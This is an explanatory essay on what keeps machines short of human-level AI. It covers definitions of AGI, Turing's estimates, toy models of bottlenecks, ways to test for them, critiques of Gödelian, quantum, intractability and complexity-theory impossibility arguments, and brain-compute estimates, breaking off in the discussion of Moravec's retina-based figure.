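# What stands between today's machines and human-level AI: testing hardware, senses, interfaces and learning as the main bottleneck

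## What the question asks and how a bottleneck is tested

Human-level artificial intelligence is a computer system that can do what people can do across nearly all tasks. Much of the literature calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though writers use that term for several different things. People who doubt that it is near disagree about why. Some think that machines lack computing power, or that current kinds of chips are the wrong hardware for a mind. Others think a machine needs senses and a body, a working connection to the software and tools that people use, or a better way of learning. For each proposed bottleneck, one can ask whether it is what holds machines back now and whether money and effort would remove it. People often mistake an argument about one of these questions for an argument about the other.

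### Turing's list

The British mathematician Alan Turing set out nearly all of the candidate bottlenecks in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to deserve discussion, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and has to work out which is which. Turing then asked whether a single computer, given adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate program, could play the game well.

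Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage that ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, or bits. He favoured the lower figures and guessed that most of the storage was used for visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if playing the imitation game well took more than 10⁹ bits, at any rate against a blind man. That is 125 megabytes, or half the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by his reckoning. The computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000 bits, so storage had to grow about 6,000-fold, which he expected engineers to achieve. He thought computers were probably fast enough already, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

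Turing wrote that "the problem is mainly one of programming" and estimated how long the work would take. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be discarded. (That comes to roughly a billion digits, about the size of the store he had in mind.) He wanted a quicker way, and proposed to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again.

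Turing discussed the senses at the end of the paper. He suggested starting with something abstract like chess, or giving the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both. He thought the machine could do without legs and eyes, and cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer. He argued that her education showed teaching can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

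Turing was dismissive of exotic hardware. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, so in his view all such computers are in a sense equivalent. Charles Babbage had designed one in the nineteenth century using wheels and cards, so Turing thought it a superficial similarity that computers and nerves both use electricity. The one candidate bottleneck he hardly discussed is the connection to tools and software, and in 1950 there was little for a machine to connect to.

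### How present systems learn

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are closer to the child machine than to the program that sixty people would have typed out. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input, and training is the process of setting them.

Suppose a network has one weight, w, which multiplies its input, and the right answer for an input of 3 is 9. With w = 2, the output is 6. The squared error is (3w − 9)², which is 9, and its slope with respect to w is 2 × (3w − 9) × 3 = −18. The slope is negative, so a slightly larger w would reduce the error. The training program raises w by a small step, say a hundredth of the slope's size, to 2.18. The output becomes 6.54, which is closer to 9, and training moves on to the next example. Real networks have billions of weights, and backpropagation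 calculates the slope for all of them in one pass.

A language model starts with random weights and learns from a vast body of text. It predicts each next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), and training uses the actual word to correct it. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of a right answer. The model makes an attempt, a person or a program rates the result, and training makes whatever led to a good rating more likely.

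This is close to the rewards and punishments that Turing proposed for his child machine. He pointed out that a pupil with no other channel receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied. His example was a child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, and who would be very sore by the end. A pass-or-fail mark on one long piece of work carries at most one bit of information, while a text of a thousand words provides a thousand corrections. Developers therefore usually train a model on text first and turn to reinforcement learning once it can do something worth rating.

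After that the weights normally stay fixed. Inference is the use of a finished model. During inference the model can still take in new material through its context window, which is the text, images and notes it can take into account at one time without changing its weights. If the window contains a user's whole project, the model can answer questions about it. Once that material leaves the window, nothing of it remains in the model unless the surrounding software has saved notes and feeds them back in.

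### Human-level with a body and without

Turing deliberately left the body out of the question. He thought the typed game had the advantage of separating physical from intellectual capacities, and he saw no reason to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) make the same choice in *A Definition of AGI*, leaving out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its actuators or sensors. They define AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they divide cognition into ten equally weighted components, including reasoning, long-term memory storage and visual processing. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for a machine that does almost all tasks, including physical ones,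 better and more cheaply than people.

Surveys of AI researchers have tended to include physical work in their definitions of human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) requires unaided machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which covers plumbing and surgery. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave most of its respondents a somewhat lower bar, which requires machines to do more than 90% of the economically relevant tasks in O*NET, an American database of occupations, better than the median person paid to do them. Manual work presumably makes up more than a tenth of those tasks, so robots would still have to do some of it better than those workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) counts only occupations that are mainly non-physical, but it requires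 the system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in them, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Each of these conditions affects which obstacles count. If "every task" includes physical tasks, then robot hands, touch and balance are all requirements, and a machine that reasons perfectly but lacks them falls short. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the definition used at Metaculus, a forecasting site, includes robotics, which lags, so meeting it could be harder than building an AI that does remote jobs or helps with scientific research. Similarly, a cap on cost can make the price of computation an obstacle. A system that did all of a lawyer's desk work at fifty times a lawyer's fee would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's definition for that reason, but its price would not count against it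 under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which doesn't mention cost.

Some definitions more or less settle the answer before any testing. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill on new tasks. Anyone who accepts that definition would look for better learning.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition considered, only those based on task performance supported the claim. It did not hold under definitions based on human psychological testing, skill acquisition or a ladder of capabilities, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing labour.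 One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the tally is weak as a measurement, but the definitions do measure different quantities. Even similar wordings can produce very different forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites survey medians of 2047 for machines that do every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Three grades of barrier

Some obstacles cannot be removed because logic or physics forbids it. No signal travels faster than light, so a robot controlled by a computer 3,000 kilometres away must wait at least a fiftieth of a second for each reply. Even so, such an obstacle may block only one approach. Engineers cannot shorten the minimum delay over that distance, but they can move the computer closer to the robot.

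Removing other obstacles requires an idea that nobody has had yet. According to Grace (2016), in *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI*, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach thought that researchers still had to understand somewhere between 12 and 200 regularities comparable to backpropagation, as well as the overall architecture of a mind. The width of that range shows how little anyone can say about how many ideas are still missing.

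The remaining grade is work that people already know how to do. Turing put storage in this grade. An engineering barrier, then, is one that known methods would remove given enough money, time and effort. A barrier is fundamental if more of the same work would not remove it, either because logic or physics prevents it or because an idea is missing.

Engineering barriers can take decades to overcome. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who gives the example of gravitational waves. Einstein predicted them in 1916, Rainer Weiss sketched the successful way to detect them in 1967, and physicists detected them in 2015. Only engineering remained after 1967, but it took 48 years, almost as long as the 51 years physicists had spent without a method.

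The claim that an idea is missing is harder to establish than either of the others, since nobody can inspect an idea that does not exist yet. In practice, critics name a capacity and argue that present methods cannot supply it. AI Impacts, a research group, collected such arguments from publications up to 2019, and took "current methods" to mean techniques already known, with no "qualitatively new ideas". The list includes causal models of the world, common sense, combining known parts into new wholes, and transferring lessons from one task to another. It also includes the objection that training to human level would need more data than anyone could gather. The group notes that every argument about a missing capacity has two premises, that human-level AI requires the capacity and that current methods cannot produce it. Showing that the capacity is required does not establish that current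 methods cannot produce it.

AI100's *Does it appear “building in how we think” works*, written by a Stanford study panel in September 2021, listed the limits that general learning methods were running into. Chip performance no longer doubled every two years or so, and model sizes could not keep growing at their recent rate. Many problems had too little data. Systems were so brittle that changing one pixel could make them mistake a bus for a banana, and they handled language without a human grasp of meaning. The panel concluded that the recent dominance of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, "may be coming to an end". Five years later the leading systems are still deep networks. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scored 6 out of 10 for reading and writing, 4 for mathematics and 0 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, while GPT-5 scored 10, 10 and 7.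 Both scored 0 for long-term memory storage.

So the line between fundamental and engineering barriers moves unevenly, and researchers disagree about why. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote in 2019 that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research was that general methods which exploit more computation win by a large margin. Brooks replied that the notable successes had also taken a good deal of human ingenuity. If Brooks is right, some obstacles that scale seemed to remove were really removed by human ideas that nobody had counted. GPT-5 doesn't settle the dispute, because it differs from GPT-4 in its training methods as well as its size.

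A barrier that seems to need only patient work can also turn out to need a different approach. Turing's plan to use sixty programmers treated human-level AI as an engineering task, but hand-written programs never achieved it. AI100 recounts that expert systems full of hand-coded specialist knowledge surpassed the general methods of the time in the 1980s, and that deep learning overtook hand-tuned methods in the 2010s. The grade given to a barrier is therefore a judgement based on the methods known at the time.

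### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the input whose improvement would raise performance most if the other inputs stayed the same. Whether a barrier is the current bottleneck is a separate question from whether it is fundamental.

Suppose performance P depends on computing power C and on the quality of learning L, and that it equals whichever is smaller, C/10 or L:

P = min(C/10, L)

When C = 100 and L = 4, C/10 is 10 and performance is 4, the smaller of the two. Raising computing power tenfold, to C = 1,000, raises C/10 to 100 but leaves performance at 4. If C stays at 100 and L rises from 4 to 12 instead, performance rises only to 10, because computing power is now the limit. Improving learning further would then have no effect without more computing power.

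People who disagree about whether more computing power would help this machine can each be right at a different stage. More computing power would not help at the start, but it would after the improvement in learning, even though the machine's computing power has not changed. A claim about a bottleneck therefore applies to a particular state of the machine, and reaching human-level AI may require removing several bottlenecks in turn.

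The same formula shows that the bottleneck can depend on how we define human-level AI. Suppose the definition includes physical tasks and performance is min(C/10, L, B), where B stands for the body, C = 100, L = 4 and B = 2. Performance is then 2, and the body is the bottleneck. If the definition excludes physical tasks, B drops out of the formula, so the same machine's performance is 4 and learning is the bottleneck.

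When inputs can replace each other, there is no single bottleneck. Suppose performance is C/10 + L, where C is computing power and L is learning. With C = 100 and L = 4, performance is 14. Adding either 60 units of computing power or 6 units of learning raises it to 20, so the choice depends on price. If a unit of computing power costs 1 and a unit of learning costs 5, the computing route costs 60 and the learning route costs 30, so it makes sense to improve learning. If the price of computing power falls to 0.4 a unit, the computing route costs 24 and becomes the cheaper option. An observer might then conclude that computing power had always been the key to intelligence, even though only its price had changed.

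Hendrycks and colleagues use both pictures without quite reconciling them. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, which is the min() case, but their headline score is a sum. GPT-5 is 30 points ahead of GPT-4 by the sum, but the two are level at zero by the minimum because neither scores anything for long-term memory storage. They warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

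Real systems seem to lie between the two formulas. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which strength in one area compensates for weakness in another. Developers use very large context windows to make up for the lack of lasting memory, and search tools to make up for unreliable recall. Long contexts help when, for instance, a model has to absorb an entire codebase, but in the researchers' view the method is costly and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. On those tasks the lack of memory limits the whole system, as in the minimum formula. Anyone who tests only on short tasks will miss this limit and conclude that the sum formula fits.

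### Three ways to test for one

The most direct way to find the bottleneck, called a relief test here, is to improve one input, hold the rest fixed, and see how much performance rises. The experimenter first picks tasks that the model has not seen, since developers sometimes train on material close to the test, and a rise then means little. The experimenter then measures the system's performance, changes one thing (for example, doubles the training data but keeps the same network and number of training steps), and measures again on the same tasks. After repeating this for each candidate, with improvements of comparable cost, the experimenter can rank the inputs. The one that raises performance most is the bottleneck.

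The most common error in a relief test is to change more than one thing at once. A new model usually has more computing power, more data, better software around it and new training methods, so comparing one year's model with the next doesn't isolate the effect of any of them. It is also easy to read too much into a result of zero. In the min() example, increasing C tenfold had no effect, even though C was the next constraint to bind.

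The growth of computer storage by 2000 was a rough relief test of Turing's estimate. By then the disk of an ordinary desktop computer held far more than 10⁹ bits, but nobody had a program that met his standard. That fits his view that storage was not the main difficulty. But GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters by AI100's count. Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and at sixteen bits each they take up 2.8 × 10¹² bits, almost three thousand times Turing's figure. The increase in storage he asked for may have been too small to show how much storage could help a machine that learns. Whether a good player of his game would fit into 10⁹ bits is still an open question.

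A substitution test, which suits claims about bodies and interfaces, has a person work through the machine's own sensors and controls. Suppose a robot with two cameras and a gripper folds 6 shirts out of 20. An operator then takes over, seeing only what the cameras show and moving only the gripper, with the same delay and time limit. If the operator folds 12 after some practice, and all 20 with bare hands, the equipment accounts for the drop from 20 to 12 and the program for the drop from 12 to 6. If the operator had folded 19 through the cameras, better cameras would be a poor investment. The test also works for office software, where the person sees only the screenshots the model receives and may use only the clicks and keystrokes available to the model.

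The usual mistake in interpreting this test is to forget the operator's experience. A person at the controls has handled cloth with real hands for decades. Their success shows that the equipment is good enough for someone who already knows how to fold shirts, but not that a machine could have learned to fold them through that equipment. The opposite mistake happens when the operator is new to the controls, because a beginner will make good equipment look bad.

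In a deprivation test, a researcher takes the supposedly necessary input away from people, or finds people who never had it, and looks at which abilities are missing or weaker. The tasks have to be ones for which the input is supposed to matter indirectly, such as reasoning about space or understanding talk about the visible world. Asking blind people to name the colour of a card would not do, because it tests sight rather than intelligence. If people without the input do as well as others, it is not necessary for those tasks. If they do worse, the size of the gap is some measure of what the input contributes.

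Turing's remark about Keller is an early, informal version of such a test, and it shows the most common way these tests go wrong. The remaining abilities compensate for the missing ones, and the experimenter concludes too much. Keller could see and hear until she was nineteen months old, and afterwards she kept touch, smell and the use of her limbs. Her education is good evidence that a person can do without sight and hearing from that age on, but much weaker evidence that a mind can do without any senses or any body. How far her case applies to machines depends on how much of a child's knowledge is innate. If a child's brain really is a notebook full of blank sheets, what a deprived child can learn is a fair guide to what a deprived machine could learn. If evolution has already filled in much of the notebook, as the critics on AI Impacts' list who stress innate knowledge believe, the child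 starts with knowledge the machine lacks, and the machine may need the missing sense more than the child does.

All three tests require the tester to name the decisive result beforehand. In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. He specified a date, a storage size, a duration and a threshold, so a test could have shown the prediction to be false. The research team that claimed in 2023 to have observed "sparks" of general intelligence in a new model had no such threshold. Aguilera Briones recounts that people largely agreed about what the model had done but quarrelled over whether it counted as general intelligence.

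In a relief test of computing power, suppose a model solves 40 of 100 new tasks. Before anyone trains a larger model with ten times the computing power and everything else fixed, both sides might agree on how to interpret its score. Computing power would count as the bottleneck if the score were at least 60, a score under 45 would be evidence against it, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

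## Arguments that no computer, or no learning machine, could do it

Some philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists think that logic or mathematics rules out human-level AI, and a few offer proofs. Their arguments don't depend on how fast chips are or on whether the machine has a body. Whether the arguments succeed depends on their premises. If one of them were sound, there would be little point in looking for the bottleneck, because no amount of money or effort would help.

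### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

In 1961 the British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel shows that the mind is not a computer. The theorem concerns formal systems, which derive theorems from fixed starting assumptions by fixed rules. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system covering a moderate amount of arithmetic, a true sentence that the system cannot prove. The sentence for a system S amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved it, S would have proved a falsehood. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, and the sentence is true.

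As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets it out, Lucas's argument runs roughly like this:

1. A computer that produces truths of arithmetic works from fixed starting points by fixed rules, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system S.
2. The computer therefore cannot produce the Gödel sentence of S.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
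4. So the person can do something the computer cannot, and the person's mind is not that computer.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. This is true even if engineers add a rule that generates infinitely many such sentences. Lucas saw his argument as a way to refute any particular machine someone might propose as a model of the mind.

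The argument depends on the premise that a person can see that the sentence is true. Gödel proved only that it is true if S is consistent, and S can prove this conditional statement too. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency. To do better than S, a person has to know that S is consistent, and if S is supposed to be that person's own reasoning, they have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas before the 1961 paper appeared. Turing had made a related point in 1950, when he answered an earlier version of the argument by saying that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits.

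Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", which people drop when they notice them. He added that in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could believe anything, and people don't. But in logics that philosophers call paraconsistent, a contradiction does not imply everything. Megill, in *Are We Paraconsistent?*, argues that Lucas can conclude at most that either we are not computers or we are computers that reason with such a logic. Paul Benacerraf raised another objection, that the mind's program may be too complicated for anyone ever to write down its Gödel sentence.

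The physicist Roger Penrose published a revised version in 1994, which runs as follows. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. F is then sound, and so is the larger system made up of F and the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the larger system's Gödel sentence is true. The larger system cannot prove that sentence, yet by assumption I am that system, which is a contradiction. So no formal system captures all my mathematical reasoning.

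The philosopher David Chalmers thought the weakest step in Penrose's argument was the claim to know that one is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott illustrated mathematicians' fallibility with Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Penrose's answer was to separate correctable slips from truths that mathematicians regard as "unassailable", but McDermott found the distinction too vague. Mathematicians would have to be able to tell the two apart for themselves, and presumably those who accepted Kempe's proof felt no less sure of it than of other results.

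Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, offers general theorems which imply that Lucas's own arithmetic would be inconsistent. Like Gödel, he holds that the incompleteness theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine. Gödel concluded that either the mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

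### Non-computable physics in the brain

Penrose concluded from his argument that the brain must exploit physics that no computer can imitate. He looked for it in quantum mechanics, which allows a particle to be in a superposition, roughly a state of being in two places at once. When the superposition collapses, one place remains. Penrose proposed that gravity causes the collapse, and that it takes a typical time

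τ = ħ/E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is an energy that grows with the amount of mass in two places and the distance between them. Together with the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff he placed the process in microtubules, which are tubes inside cells built from a protein called tubulin. Their theory is known as Orch OR, short for orchestrated objective reduction.

McQueen (2023) reports in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* that Penrose and Hameroff set τ at 25 milliseconds to match the brain rhythms of 40 cycles a second that neuroscientists associate with consciousness. E is then about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, which on their assumptions requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in some 20,000 nerve cells. All of these tubulins would have to stay in a joint superposition for the full 25 milliseconds. According to *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a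 Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated, by calculation rather than measurement, that the surroundings would destroy a superposition in microtubules within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is too short by a factor of about 250 billion.

Experiments have tested a related theory by the physicist Lajos Diósi, who arrived at the same formula for τ and added equations for how the collapse unfolds. In his equations, the collapse constantly jostles charged particles, which makes them give off faint radiation. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation in the Gran Sasso laboratory under an Italian mountain and excluded what they called the "natural parameter-free version" of the Diósi-Penrose model. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked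 on that experiment, explain in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* that the result did not refute gravity-related collapse, although people later claimed it had. Penrose's formula by itself predicts no radiation, so neither Gran Sasso nor the stricter searches since then tested it.

A direct test would put a tiny mirror into a superposition of two positions and measure whether the signs of superposition disappear after a time ħ/E. Penrose and three other physicists proposed such an experiment, but isolating the mirror from heat and other disturbances is still very difficult. If the superposition clearly outlasted the predicted time, Penrose's formula would be wrong. If it disappeared at the predicted time, the result would support the formula, but researchers would still have to find superpositions lasting milliseconds in living nerve cells.

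Even that would not show that the process is non-computable. In Diósi's theory the outcomes of collapse are random, and a computer with a source of random numbers can imitate them. Penrose's argument requires outcomes that follow a pattern no program could generate, and no finite list of results can establish that, because for any finite list there is a program that prints it. Even if Penrose were right, the barrier would apply to ordinary computers but not necessarily to all machines, since engineers who understood the physics might build a device that uses it.

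### Whether learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that the mind may be a kind of computation. They claim that nobody could find the right program by machine learning, because the problem is intractable.

A problem is intractable if every method of solving it needs an amount of work that eventually outgrows any fixed power of the problem's size. Suppose the size is n = 100. A method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, which is nothing. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰, or 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. Adding one to n doubles the time, so a computer twice as fast gains almost nothing. Intractable problems are possible to solve in principle, and small cases may be easy. (Formally, van Rooij and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard,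 which makes it intractable if a widely believed but unproved conjecture in computer science holds.)

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution of situations paired with the behaviour people might show in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves like the people in the examples.

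The required accuracy is very low. If there are two possible behaviours and people would choose one of them, a coin toss is right 50% of the time. For situations that take 1,000 bits to describe, a program need only beat that by one in a thousand, which means being right 50.1% of the time. Ingenia also doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries. If the problem is hard under these lenient requirements, it must be at least as hard under stricter ones.

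The proof relies on a result about a different problem. Given pairs of inputs and outputs, the task is to tell whether a short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than chance, when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the pairs several times, test the resulting programs on fresh pairs, and see whether the best one beat chance. That would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible, so she has no such method.

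van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", however impressive it looks. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, since putting the pieces together quickly would amount to a fast solution of the whole problem.

The proof depends on what it assumes about the examples. In Hirahara's problem, the pairs can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. The proof therefore needs Ingenia's method to work on all such distributions, though she only wants it to work on human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this mismatch as the error. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and natural images are nothing like random dots. The distributions on which learners are known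 to fail are more like the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can recover it. Nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles such output.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "labels for the images in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The mathematics is unchanged, so the proof would imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would also imply that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable, although that task is trivial.

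Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. A repair could instead focus on a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn, such as the messages of a person who encrypts with a secret key. But no human observer could predict those messages either, so a machine's failure would tell us little. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The networks that mastered ImageNet had a bias well suited to images. Guerzhoy claims to have shown only that the learnability of human behaviour is still an open question. That seems right to methodological purists and optimists alike, since a bias suited to human behaviour may or may not be within reach.

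The argument also has to account for children, who learn to behave as the people around them do from limited experience and within about two decades. They could not do this if it were intractable for every method. A defender of the proof can plausibly reply that children start with a lot of innate structure, but would then be conceding that the task is tractable for a learner with the right starting structure, which is Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias.

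The defender might then say that finding the right structure is the intractable part. Evolution found it, but without having to match an existing target. It produced some creature, and whatever that creature did became human behaviour. Ingenia has the harder problem of matching behaviour that already exists, so evolution's success doesn't refute the theorem. It does show that intelligence at our level can arise without anyone solving Ingenia's problem, and human-level AI requires only intelligence at that level.

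### Whether mathematics can model a mind

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate an argument from their 2022 book. It has nothing to do with computing speed:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Such a system keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium, and has no fixed set of possible states.
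2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce what human intelligence does.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on their claim about the limits of mathematics, which they support with the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so after 100 rounds a starting stake of £100 grows to about £13,000 on average across all possible gamblers. But a win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a gambler who wins half the rounds is left with about 52 pence. A few enormous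 winners pull up the average, while most gamblers lose nearly all their money.

Machine learning reduces a network's average error on past examples, but theory guarantees a similar error on future cases only if they come from the same distribution as those examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never meets this condition, because situations keep arising that the past did not contain.

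The process in the gambling example is non-ergodic, yet a one-line program models it completely, so non-ergodicity alone can't be what makes a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, so they need some further reason why those systems can't be modelled. Their point about distributions is sound, but it shows only that success isn't guaranteed. A student who has practised on old exam papers has no guarantee of passing this year's exam either, but may still pass.

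Landgrebe and Smith deal more successfully with two arguments from the other side. One is a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They reply, correctly, that the theorem doesn't show whether training will find the right weights. The other is the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. They answer that this is a conjecture, and that using it would require specifying the state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. They are surely right that nobody will do this soon, but it is an obstacle to copying a particular brain, which developers of neural networks aren't trying to do. They accept that language models are workable partial models, good enough for mostly correct syntax, but their premises don't settle how far partial models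 can go.

### A checklist for impossibility claims

More such arguments will certainly appear, and a reader without the mathematics can still ask some useful questions about them.

- Does the argument prove too much? Replace human-level AI with something that plainly exists, as Guerzhoy did with ImageNet, and see whether the reasoning still goes through. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley did something similar to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people can assert it without contradicting themselves and Lucas can't, but that hardly makes his mind inferior to theirs.
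- Does it concern perfect performance or merely human performance? Penrose's argument needs a mathematician whose considered judgements are never wrong. A machine that makes mistakes and corrects some of them is outside its scope, and it might still do a mathematician's job. van Rooij and colleagues set a low bar for accuracy, but they require success on every distribution, which no person achieves.
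- Does it predict a failure that somebody could observe? van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". They also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, which makes it hard to see what result could count against them.

Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper does poorly on the first question. They are strict materialists, and they write that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic situations without any preparation. So at least one physical system copes with an open-ended world, and it developed without anyone writing down a model of it. They would need to show that training cannot produce a system that copes in the same way, and a general argument about complex systems doesn't show this.

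They also ask for more than human performance. They say that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one possible history and could not predict an open environment. But the same is true of a person, so a simulation that managed as well as the person would be human-level.

Landgrebe and Smith do better at predicting an observable failure. They expect tests with constantly renewed, unpublished material to show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", tokens being the word fragments that language models process. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long request to a language model is a sequence absent from its training material. Their evidence also doesn't establish that machines fail on new material. Leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair. Comparable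 models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out. Its makers designed that test to limit leaks of test material into training data. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer tasks are also harder, and that flawed benchmarks don't prove machines incapable. The drop is a good reason to distrust the older score, but the models still solved some unfamiliar problems.

Landgrebe and Smith don't say what result would change their minds. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, makes the weaker claim that neither scaling nor any single advance in design will produce AGI, and promises a family of benchmarks and a refuting result for each of five predictions. Landgrebe and Smith could do the same, for example by commissioning new tasks every year, written after the models' training had ended and all equally difficult for people. If people kept scoring 80% and each new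 generation of models stayed near zero, their claim would look much stronger. If the models' scores rose towards 80% year after year, the claim would be hard to keep believing.

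## Whether there is enough computing power

The simplest explanation of why machines fall short of people is that they compute less than a brain does. If so, machines should do markedly better as they approach the brain's rate of computation. A machine that far exceeded that rate and still fell short would be evidence against this explanation. Testing it requires an estimate of how fast the brain computes.

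A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Computing power is usually measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Brains don't work by doing this kind of arithmetic, so the estimates below describe how much of it a computer would need to do a brain's work.

### Scaling up from the eye

In the early 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. His student Hans Moravec came to doubt this because their laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time, as Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

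Moravec based his best-known estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, and he took each of them to report an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each such detection. The retina's work therefore comes to

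10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) scaled up from the retina to the whole brain, which is about 100,000 times as large, and estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. He expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach that speed in the 2020s.

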